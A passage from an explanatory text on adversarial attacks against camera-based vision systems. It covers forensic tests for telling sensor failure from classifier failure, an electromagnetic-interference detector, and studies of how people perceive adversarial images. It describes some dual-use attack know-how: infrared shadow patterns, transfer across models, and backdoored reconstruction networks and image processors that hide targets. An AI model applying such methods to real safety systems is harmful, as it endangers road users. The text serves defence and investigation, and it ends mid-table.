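This is a digital attack on the interpretation stage, though it imitates the sensing stage. The true class depends on the picture's origin, and people can't reliably tell by looking whether a realistic picture came from a camera, so a reference observer is of little use here.

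### Does a sensor attack need knowledge of the model?

Xiao and colleagues think it is crucial that sensor attacks on systems with neural networks exploit weaknesses in the network. They reason that the relationship between sensor data and the network's output is complex, and that networks can often extract what they need from partly corrupted data. Attackers who can't obtain gradients can instead try different attack settings and observe the network's outputs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some weaknesses are simple enough to find by hand, such as a detector's misclassification of tiny groups of points in laser rangefinder data.

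Not every attack needs both the camera and the classifier. Flooding a sensor with light requires no knowledge of the model. Rolling-shutter stripes that weren't designed for a particular network hid most objects from detectors, and electromagnetic interference chosen only for its visible distortion made one face matcher reject every genuine pair. In these cases, the attacker only needed the system to miss something and didn't have to control what it reported instead.

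An attacker who can control the image well enough can also get a specific false answer without knowing the model. The unoptimised ghost produced the desired road sign in 41% of cases at one metre. A clear projected stop sign, like the one forged on a car's internal network, exploits no weakness in the classifier.

The rule fits better when the attacker wants a particular label but has only coarse control, as with the ghost at five metres or the striped mug. It also fits when the change has to be small, since random delays in the optics had almost no effect. *ISPCloak* is a borderline case. Zhao and colleagues began with an idea about what detectors miss, which is close to finding a weakness by hand, and didn't use any detector's outputs to guide the changes.

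Keeping a classifier secret may make it harder for an attacker with only a coarse sensor effect to make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to keep the sign from being detected.

### When a neural network is part of the camera

Some systems record far fewer measurements than the picture has pixels and reconstruct the rest with a program. This technique, compressive sensing, can make sensors cheaper or reduce the radiation dose of a medical scan. In simplified form,

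m = A · scene

x = R(m)

where A describes the measurement and R the reconstruction, now often a neural network. R belongs to the sensing stage because it produces the finished image x, but it learns from examples, as a classifier does, and can have similar weaknesses. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes adversarial perturbations that significantly degrade the reconstructed picture, before any classifier is involved.

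For example, suppose a linear measurement reduces one pattern in the scene to a hundredth of its strength. R has to multiply it by 100 to restore it, so an error of 0.01 in the measurement becomes an error of 1 in the picture, the full brightness range. The paper's analysis of linear reconstruction shows that training against worst-case errors dampens such patterns, which limits how much the error grows but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

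Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Compressive Sensing on the Security of Computer Vision Systems*, tested systems in which a classifier labels the reconstructed picture. They used three reconstruction networks, three classifiers, and pictures of faces, everyday objects and chest X-rays. The attacker altered the picture before compression, with an ε of 0.005 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 or 13 brightness steps.

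An attacker who knew the classifier but not the reconstruction network usually did much worse. On face images with a ResNet classifier, the reconstruction network CSNet lowered the rate of successful attacks by 93 percentage points at the smaller ε and 92 at the larger. A simpler network, SDA, lowered it by 62 points at the smaller ε but only 3 at the larger.

This protection depended mostly on the attacker not knowing the networks. When the attacker knew both networks and used the larger ε, compression lowered the success rate by at most two points. At the smaller ε, CSNet and SDA still gave some protection, but a third network, ISTA-Net, made attacks up to 25 points more successful than without compression. Cheng and colleagues found that all three networks enlarged the perturbations, ISTA-Net most of all. Part of the sensing stage thus amplified a pattern designed to mislead the classifier.

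A dishonest supplier could also tamper with the reconstruction network. Cheng and colleagues trained such networks to make a classifier confuse one chosen class with another, while keeping the reconstructed pictures similar to the originals. If a person can still recognise the object in x, the misclassification is a failure of interpretation as defined here, even though the tampering took place in the sensing stage.

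Zhao and colleagues cite a different attack, Neural Invisibility Cloak, which uses a hidden function in an AI-based ISP to erase chosen targets from the camera's pictures. Sensing has failed because x no longer shows the target. Shielding the lens or the wiring would not help in either case, because the fault is in the weights of a network that the camera's owner may have bought from someone else.

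## How can an investigator tell which stage failed?

Suppose a car labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and an investigator has the stored image. To find out whether sensing or interpretation failed, the investigator can replace one part of the chain from sign to label at a time and see whether the error disappears. Replacing only one part is difficult, so each test leaves some doubt.

### Photographing the scene again

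The investigator puts a camera known to work where the car's camera was and photographs the sign under the same conditions, if possible while the suspected attack is still under way. If the car's picture contains a coloured stripe and the new one shows an ordinary sign, the car's camera recorded something false. If both pictures show stickers, the car's camera worked properly.

A second camera can help show whether the first one's sensor failed only if it lacks the suspected weakness. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared lamp through a printed film to cast a pattern of small shadows onto a traffic sign. People could not see the pattern, but the camera recorded it. When the team switched to a camera with a different sensor, nine of the ten patterns they tested still produced the chosen wrong label. Both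 cameras were sensitive to infrared light, so comparing their pictures would have suggested that the pattern was visible to people. A camera with a filter that blocks infrared would have been a better choice for the comparison.

Two pictures of the same scene are never identical. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanged laboratory scene with three cameras at 30-second intervals. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between one picture and the next. Even differences that nobody would notice can change a label. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart with a phone that nobody touched in between. The same classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other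 "bubble". So a correct label for a new picture doesn't prove that the old picture was faulty. It is safer to take many pictures and look for differences in content, such as a missing letter.

Testing a suspicious sticker in a laboratory can mislead in the same way. *AdvScene* optimised patches for an object in one scene and then tested them on the same kind of object in other scenes, where they produced the chosen label hardly more often than no patch did. If the sticker has no effect in the laboratory, the original surroundings may have been part of the attack, and the camera may have been working properly.

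### Asking a reference observer

This test changes only the observer. The investigator gives the same stored image to a reference observer without revealing the expected answer. If the observer reports a stop sign, the car's model misinterpreted the image.

A wrong answer from the observer is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the image no longer shows a stop sign or that the observer has the same weakness as the car's model. Reference models often share that weakness. Zimmer and colleagues calculated infrared patterns for four traffic-sign networks in simulation and tried each set on all four. The patterns caused errors in 95–98% of cases on the network they were made for, and in 56–77% on the others. An investigator who used one of these other networks as the reference model would often have concluded that the camera had ruined the image.

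A reference model with a different structure is a better choice, but no guarantee. *STROKE* reports that attacks transfer moderately well between related convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and less well between convolutional networks and transformers. An attacker can prepare for this by optimising against several models at once. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a camouflage pattern for cars, and reports that on a 1:18 scale model car the pattern succeeded in 73% of cases against convolutional networks and 71% against transformers.

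The observer should see both the full photograph and the cropped, shrunken version that the network received. If only the full photograph is legible, the failure came from preparing the image for the network.

### Trying an ordinary disturbance of the same strength

For physical attacks, the equivalent of the comparison with random noise is to apply an unoptimised disturbance of the same strength, such as a plain patch of the same size or, as in the pulsed-light study, continuous light and random flashing. If the unoptimised disturbance causes far fewer errors than the attack, the attack's pattern matters, but if it causes as many, there is no reason to think that the attacker exploited a peculiarity of the model.

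Zimmer and colleagues confirmed that a plain spot of infrared light, without the film, left the labels correct. In simulation, optimised patterns succeeded in 90.6% of cases on average, about twice as often as randomly placed squares. The errors therefore depended partly on the shadows themselves and partly on where they fell.

Two disturbances can be equally strong when measured by the number of pixels they change, yet do different amounts of damage. A grey square over the letters of a stop sign does more damage than an identical square on its border. An optimised square may therefore do far better than a random one because the attacker has found the spot where it hides the most evidence, and the picture really has become illegible. Only a reference observer can rule out this possibility, so comparing the two squares is not enough to show which stage failed.

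### Comparing the raw readings with the finished image

An investigator who has the sensor's raw readings can use a second, trusted ISP to turn them into a new image. If the sign is clear in the new image but missing from the original, the car's ISP lost it. If a stripe crosses both images, the problem arose earlier, in the light, the lens, the sensor or the readout.

Here too, a changed label is weaker evidence than changed content. Cidon and colleagues converted the same raw photographs with two programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, and ran one classifier on the results. Accuracy was similar, at 54.8% and 50.0%, but for 14.1% of the photographs the classifier was right about one version and wrong about the other. There was no attacker, and neither program was defective. An attacker can also design changes to the raw data that mislead a model only behind one particular ISP, and the two pictures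 may then look the same.

Some "raw" files have already been processed. Kühr and colleagues note that many sensors correct defective pixels, adjust the tone and reduce noise before any data leaves the chip. Phone makers also often don't allow access to the earliest data. Only two of the five phones that Cidon and colleagues tested could save raw files, and even those files may already have gone through part of the ISP. If the sensor merges several exposures internally, the raw file can already contain merging errors.

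### Detecting electromagnetic interference

Raw data can also include "optically black" pixels, which many sensors have in a few columns along the edge. An opaque layer blocks light from reaching them, but they are otherwise identical to normal pixels, and the camera uses them to measure how much signal the sensor produces in darkness. Their values should hardly change with the scene, but a radio signal that disturbs the readout of a row affects that row's black pixels too.

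*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* describes an alarm based on the sensor's black pixels. The software calculates how widely their values vary and reports an attack if the variation exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to check many rows. Let N(v) be the probability that normal noise stays at or below v. If an attack raises the black pixels by δ and the alarm threshold is θ, the attack goes unnoticed in one row with probability N(θ − δ), and in all r affected rows with probability

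N(θ − δ)ʳ

If an attack has a 50% chance of escaping notice in each row, an attack on ten rows would escape completely about once in 1,000 times. This assumes that the rows are independent, which is optimistic because the same signal affects neighbouring rows in similar ways.

The team tested four common sensors. For each one, they set the threshold so that the alarm missed attacked frames as often as it went off on clean ones:

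| Sensor | Attacked frames detected | False alarms on clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

The method needs no extra hardware and takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A neural network the team trained for the same task made no errors in their test but took 100 to 200 milliseconds per frame.

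At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would mean about 49 false alarms a minute, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers suggest a majority vote over several frames. They also calculate that an attacker has practically no chance of escaping detection in 30 successive frames, because 0.027³⁰ is about 10⁻⁴⁷. This again assumes that misses in different frames are independent. An attack whose frequency and power escape the alarm in one frame will probably escape it in the next, so the real chance must be much higher.

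The experiments have other limits. Most commercial sensors don't give users access to their black pixels, so the team imitated them by covering normal pixels with opaque material. The antenna was never more than 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at that distance the attack no longer had a visible effect. The team set the thresholds using the same data it used to measure the error rates, so new conditions could produce more errors. The researchers report that a large sensor manufacturer confirmed the method is feasible in practice.

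An alarm would be good evidence that something disturbed the sensor, but it wouldn't establish that the disturbance caused the wrong label, since two of the programs in the face-recognition experiment made no errors despite the interference. An investigator could conclude even less from the absence of an alarm, because stickers, lasers and flickering lamps leave the black pixels unchanged, so they wouldn't trigger one.

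### Changing the camera, then the model

In the most informative test, the investigator first changes the camera while keeping the same model, then runs the same pictures through a different model.

Changing the camera can change a classifier's label even without an attack. Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures. A single classifier with fixed weights labelled all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Two phones would disagree on fewer pictures than five. Still, if a single picture gets the right label with a replacement camera, that is weak evidence that the original camera was at fault.

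An invented example shows what the combined test adds. An investigator photographs road signs with and without a flickering lamp that puts stripes into the picture. The target model, which is the one in the car, and a reference model then label the same photographs. The numbers are error rates:

| | Target model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked capture | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
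| Clean capture | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Difference | 85 points | 6 points | 79 points |

The attack adds 85 points to the target model's error rate but only 6 to the reference model's. Using the target model instead of the reference model adds 80 points when the lamp is on but only 1 when it is off. The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the part of the error that neither change explains by itself:

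(90 − 5) − (10 − 4) = 85 − 6 = 79 points

The lowest error rate is 4%. The target model alone adds 1 point and the attack alone adds 6, so if the two effects added up, the target model would get 11% of the attacked pictures wrong. It gets 90% wrong, and the other 79 points appear only when the attack and the target model are combined.

In the table, the target model mislabels 90% of the attacked pictures and the reference model mislabels 10%, so for at least 80% of the pictures the target model is wrong and the reference model is right. Those pictures still contained the evidence needed to label them correctly, so interpretation failed. The attack also depended on the camera recording the stripes, since the target model rarely makes errors without them. A camera that does not record the stripes would have prevented most of the errors, and so would a different model.

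If the reference model had mislabelled 88% of the attacked pictures, the interaction would be (90 − 5) − (88 − 4) = 1 point. The stripes might then have destroyed the evidence, or the two models might share a weakness, and an investigator couldn't tell which from the table.

The investigator also can't use the four error rates to distinguish a flickering lamp from a sticker, because a sticker that the camera records perfectly could produce the same rates. To find out whether the camera recorded the scene correctly, the investigator still has to photograph the attacked scene with a working camera.

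The size of an interaction depends on how it is measured. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical research, distinguishes between adding effects and multiplying them. In the example, the attack multiplies the reference model's error rate by 2.5, and the target model's error rate on clean pictures is 1.25 times the reference model's. Multiplying these effects would give an error rate of 4% × 2.5 × 1.25 = 12.5%, still far below 90%. The conclusion is the same on both scales here, but it might not be if the differences were smaller. The guideline also warns that neither calculation identifies a particular mechanism.

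An interaction can also appear by chance. If each of the four groups contained 100 different pictures, the margin of error for the interaction would be about 10 points in either direction. With ten pictures per group, it would be about 32 points, so an interaction of 20 points would be meaningless.

### Published tests with several cameras and models

Attack studies often vary the camera and the model separately. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports that a patch succeeded about half the time against one detector with each of three cameras, and that other detectors were tested separately. Zimmer and colleagues also tested their second camera separately from the other networks. Such results show that an attack transfers, but not whether a particular camera makes a particular model more vulnerable.

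The face-recognition experiment covers all four cells of the table, though with only one phone. Interference added 99.3 percentage points to the error rate of the DINOv3-based program and nothing to buffalo_l's, so the interaction is 99.3 points, larger than in the invented example.

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested each of 12 model configurations on printed pictures photographed in four ways, with no attacker involved. The team printed 20 ImageNet pictures small or large and photographed them with or without zoom, using the same lights and camera. With automatic exposure, the models' average accuracy ranged from 53.9% for small prints without zoom to 87.6% for large prints with zoom.

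The models did not suffer equally. These are the error rates for three of them:

| Model | Small print, no zoom | Large print, with zoom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 28.7% | 51.3 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on distorted pictures | 35.7% | 28.3% | 7.3 points |
| DINOv2-g | 11.0% | 5.0% | 6.0 points |

Comparing the ordinary ResNet-50 with DINOv2-g gives an interaction of 45.3 points. A large interaction shows only that one model performs much worse than another under a particular change in the pictures. That change can be as ordinary as a small print size, so a large interaction is not evidence of an attack. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same structure, so the difference between them must come from training. With only 20 pictures, the exact numbers are uncertain.

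Researchers can run such tests on car cameras with an open-source testbed from Kühr and colleagues, which can change settings at every layer, from the sensor to the application.

### Why the shares of blame do not add up

After an accident, a court or an insurer may want to know what percentage of the error was the camera's fault. The invented example has no single answer. Removing the attack on the camera would cut the error rate from 90% to 5%, eliminating 94% of the errors. Using the reference model instead would cut it from 90% to 10%, eliminating 89%. These shares overlap, since they add up to 183%.

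Epidemiologists also face this problem. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* explains that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes do not generally add up to their joint share, and can total more than 100%. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes a model that helps explain why. In this model, a cause produces a disease only as part of a complete set, and removing any member of the set prevents the disease. Most errors in the invented example need both the stripes and the target model, so they count fully towards each.

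A camera maker could therefore truthfully say that a different model would have prevented 89% of the errors, and the model's developer could reply that a better camera would have prevented 94%. The percentages are useful for choosing a remedy, but who should have foreseen the problem depends on what each company promised and knew.

### Records to keep after an incident

None of these tests is possible if the system stores only the final label. Yuan and colleagues also lacked the records they needed, though under much easier conditions, when they tried to reproduce a published collection of photographs. Models had done far worse on that collection's automatic-exposure photographs than on the team's own pictures. The camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each print, leaving the print too dark, but the team could not check this because they had neither the uncropped originals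 nor the exposure data.

An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Raw frames, with the black pixels, from before and after the error | Processing with another ISP; search for stripes, saturation and interference |
| The uncropped finished image and the exact version the network received | Tests with a reference observer; errors from cropping or shrinking |
| Exposure time, sensitivity, aperture and metering area for every exposure | Repeating the capture; checking whether flicker or blur was possible |
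| Version and settings of the ISP and the compression software | Reproducing the finished image |
| The model's version and weights, and its scores for all classes | Rerunning the model; seeing how narrow the decision was |
| Time stamps and a checksum of the image at each step | Finding where the data changed |

The exposure data matter because each setting changes the picture differently. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) explains that a slower shutter brightens the image but blurs movement, and that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people find attractive, which may not be the best ones for a model. Since a car's software can adjust the exposure in response to earlier images, the investigator also needs the frames before the error.

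Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, can reveal differences that nobody would see. Cidon and colleagues ran the same classifier on the same image files on five phones, and 0.64% of the pictures received conflicting labels. The checksums of the opened images showed that two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently from the other three. The conflicts disappeared with PNG files, which store every pixel exactly, so the processors had not caused them. An investigator who reruns the right model on the right file can still get a different label if different software opens the file.

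Raw frames take up a lot of space. A five-megapixel sensor that records 10 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second produces about 190 megabytes a second, or 11 gigabytes a minute. A car could hold only the last minute of frames, continuously overwriting older ones, and save that minute only after a collision, sudden braking or a driver's intervention. This would miss any error that nobody noticed at the time, such as ignoring a stop sign at an empty junction.

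## Do people see what the classifier reports?

People are the obvious reference observers, because if they can still read a sign in the recorded image, the sensing stage must have preserved it. In early attack studies, researchers mostly assumed how people would answer without testing them, but psychologists and computer scientists have since shown adversarial images to several thousand people.

Most of these experiments asked people to guess a machine's label or choose between two answers, rather than simply say what was in the picture, because they were designed to test whether neural networks process images as people do. A forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the listed options, can reveal an influence too weak for them to notice. But it also makes guesses look like recognition, since someone who recognises nothing will still be right half the time with two options. *A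 New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with an extra "Cannot tell" button for this reason. An investigator who wants to know whether an image still shows a stop sign also needs to offer that option.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In seven of them, they told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to work out what those labels were.

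Five of the experiments used fooling images, computer-generated patterns that show no real object but that a network confidently labels as one. For example, the classifier AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". The other three used altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer renderings of objects, made with the same method as the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

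In the simplest experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Most people still did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images.

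Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. They objected to counting the people who beat chance, because this hides how narrowly they beat it. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a person with two matches and 46 mismatches counts as agreeing with the machine. The original analysis also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine:

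P(two or more matches) + ½ · P(one match) ≈ 26.4% + ½ · 37.2% ≈ 45%

The average share of matching answers gives a different impression:

| Pictures and options | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
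| Fooling images, 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

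With 48 labels to choose from, people picked the classifier's label about five times as often as expected by chance, but they disagreed with it on nine pictures out of ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on as many as half of the pictures. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures, and a few pictures with high agreement raised the average. One of these looked so much like a chain-link fence that it could hardly be called adversarial.

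### How the options and images change the result

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. In one, they showed ten of the fooling images with four labels each, so chance was 25%. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the team picked wrong labels that also suited the picture, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, a network labelled an orange curve "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, but the curve could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People could rule out labels that didn't fit, but could rarely pick the machine's label from several that did.

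Picking the rival labels by hand was bound to make the task harder, so 28.5% is no better a measure of agreement than 49.8%. The gap between them shows that an agreement rate means little without the list of options people were given.

The choice of images mattered just as much. When the team used the patterns that people had rated least like their supposed class, agreement fell below chance, even though the same algorithm had produced these patterns and the networks were just as confident. The team also used a gradient attack to generate its own static-like images. People matched these to the right class no more often than chance, and no individual image did significantly better.

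Another experiment used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. Pairs of networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible. An attack that transfers between networks may therefore not transfer to people.

The altered digits are better than fooling images for testing whether evidence for the right answer survives an attack, because fooling images have no true class. Earlier research had found that people still read the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone asked people which digit they would choose if they couldn't give their first impression. Someone can read a 4 and also notice that it looks a little like a 7. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to choose one label and can't make this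 distinction.

They also doubted that people could decipher very faint changes spread over a whole photograph, and suggested that the limits of the eye might be why. A network receives the exact pixel values, which a person's eyes may not pick up from a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, since networks also mislabel objects after obvious changes of colour or pose. Why people overlook a perturbation matters for theories of vision, but not for finding the stage that failed, as long as they read the sign correctly.

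### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to mislead people. They optimised each one against ten networks at once and blurred the networks' input as the human eye does away from the centre of vision. The perturbations were clearly visible, with an ε of 32, four times the common digital limit of 8.

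The experiment had 38 participants. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of black-and-white noise, and the participant then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered pictures, so a weak influence can show up as a change in their error rate.

As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and texture of the change but destroyed its alignment with the object. The upright perturbations misled two other networks in 57–89% of cases, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' labels. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, put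 the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

People may have made more mistakes because the upright perturbation hid more of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane altered to make a classifier report "dog", and still offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People chose the attacker's class significantly more often than half the time. Poor picture quality could not explain this, because it would not make one wrong answer more likely than the other.

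The team believed that people with unlimited time would generally still recognise the original object. The follow-up tested this with 50 people, using images of cats and dogs. Even though the attack was unusually strong, they chose the wrong animal in only 13.5% of cases with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference may arise because the perturbation covers important details, which would also explain part of the effect when images were shown briefly.

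### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

The main experiments in the follow-up used much weaker perturbations, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side. In one experiment, both might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to choose which looked more like a cat. Recognising the omelette could not help, since it was in both pictures. If the perturbations had no influence on people, participants would choose each picture half the time.

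Each design left a different loophole:

- **More or less like itself** (389 people): both pictures showed a cat, for example, one altered to raise the network's score for "cat" and the other to lower it. People could have chosen the sharper picture.
- **Altered or mirrored** (396 people): one picture had a perturbation towards a wrong class and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. People could have chosen the more distorted picture, though a separate test suggested that they did not.
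- **Two wrong classes** (389 people): this was the omelette experiment. The answers changed with the question, so a general preference for one picture could not explain them, but people may have understood such an odd question in different ways.

In all three designs, people chose the networks' favoured picture more than half the time. Averaged over the four perturbation strengths, the rate exceeded 50% by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first design and by 5 to 7 in the other two. With an ε of only 2, people in the omelette experiment made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to design the perturbations made it in 85.3%.

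A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. Suppose an observer follows the perturbation in a share q of trials and guesses in the rest, so that half of the guesses match by luck:

share of predicted choices = q + (1 − q)/2 = ½ + q/2

For people, 52% gives a q of 4%. For the network, 85.3% gives about 71%.

The experiment could detect such a small effect because it was large. Each person made 96 scored choices. If these were evenly divided among the four strengths, the 389 people made 9,336 choices at an ε of 2, and guessing would typically move the average by only about half a percentage point. The effect's standardised size (Cohen's d) was 0.18, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

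In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and that people still see the original object clearly when machines no longer identify it. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even at an ε of 16.

The perturbations therefore bias people slightly but don't fool them as they fool machines. Only the second finding shows whether sensing or interpretation failed. The slight bias suggests that the perturbation contains some evidence for the wrong class, but people's correct answers show that the picture contains much more evidence for the right one. A network that wrongly labels the picture "cat" has given the weaker evidence far too much weight.

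The type of network used to make a perturbation affects how strongly it influences people. In a direct comparison, 396 participants more often chose pictures altered with transformers than pictures altered with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which may be why they influenced people more.

### Recognisable shapes in the noise

A perturbation made for one network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues found that averaging perturbations from many networks reveals recognisable shapes (*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, 2023). For each of 200 photographs, they generated perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

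Averaging the perturbations from 270 networks keeps any shape they share at full strength. If the noise were independent across networks, averaging would shrink it by a factor of √270, or about 16.

The team increased the contrast of the averaged perturbations and showed them, without the photographs, to people. Twelve people labelled each quarter of the set, choosing from 20 classes. With the highest and lowest score in each group removed, the average accuracy was 80.7%, while guessing would give 5%. The team did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but the classifier VGG-16 labelled 5.5% of those correctly, compared with 56.0% of the averaged ones.

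The correct answer in this test was the object in the original photograph, not the label that the attack produced. In one example, the averaged perturbation was shaped like a frog, and subtracting it from a photograph of a tree frog made a network report an African chameleon. People who recognise the frog in the perturbation are not seeing the chameleon that the classifier reports. The attack adds a faint negative of the object, which reduces the object's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect.

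At a strength of about five brightness steps, the averaged perturbations also reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. Changing only the object's area reduced accuracy to 32–37%, depending on the attack, and changing only the background reduced it to 61–69%, even though the background was larger.

The attack removes very little of the evidence for the right answer. Suppose a frog has a brightness of 140 and the leaf behind it has a brightness of 100. Darkening the frog by five and brightening the leaf by five reduces the difference from 40 to 30, and a person would still easily see the frog.

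Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the new class instead. When the team altered an image of a hen towards the class "cock", the hen's crest became larger and redder. This worked best for closely related classes. With unrelated classes, the changes tended to cancel out because different networks produced different ones. There are many ways, for example, to make a car look slightly more like a snake.

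### When an attack changes what people see

Perturbations calculated with an adversarially trained network can change what people say they see in a picture. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed 119 people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest strength in their main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same strength from a conventionally trained network had almost no effect.

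These changes were larger than in most digital attacks. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the perturbation to 30, with 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical change per value was therefore up to

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. If most people no longer see a dog in such a picture, a network that reports another animal has not necessarily misinterpreted it. The attacker has changed the content of the image, much like the intruder who pasted a stop sign into a car's video.

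Attacks held to smaller limits can also change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that processes each picture at several resolutions. Even with changes of at most 8/255, the successful attacks "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways.

An adversarially trained network makes errors that have more in common with those people's errors, so it might seem a convenient replacement for them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,008 computer-generated pictures. They designed each picture to make two adversarially trained classifiers disagree. For example, one might report a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each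 picture.

The four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers being compared agrees with any given answer. Their scores therefore show only that none was noticeably closer to people than the others. A classifier that judged as people do would have reached about 86%.

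A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, which had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that withstood attacks better did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues designed the pictures to make such classifiers disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. But unusual pictures are the ones for which an investigator needs a reference observer, and for these a few people are a safer choice than another network.

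## Where inside the network does the error begin?

When a network mislabels a picture that people can recognize, the interpretation stage has failed, but that stage can contain a hundred layers. An attack could make the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, extract the wrong features, or it could leave the features nearly intact and exploit how the late layers weigh them. The location of the error matters to developers because they often reuse one network's early layers in another. If only the late layers were at fault, developers could retrain those and keep the rest.

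### How the disturbance grows

One way to look for the fault is to compare the features of ordinary and altered pictures after different layers. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, did this with the network VGG16 and handwritten digits. For each altered digit, they searched a set of ordinary digits for the one with the most similar features and checked whether it belonged to the right class. It did so at these rates:

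| Digits | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
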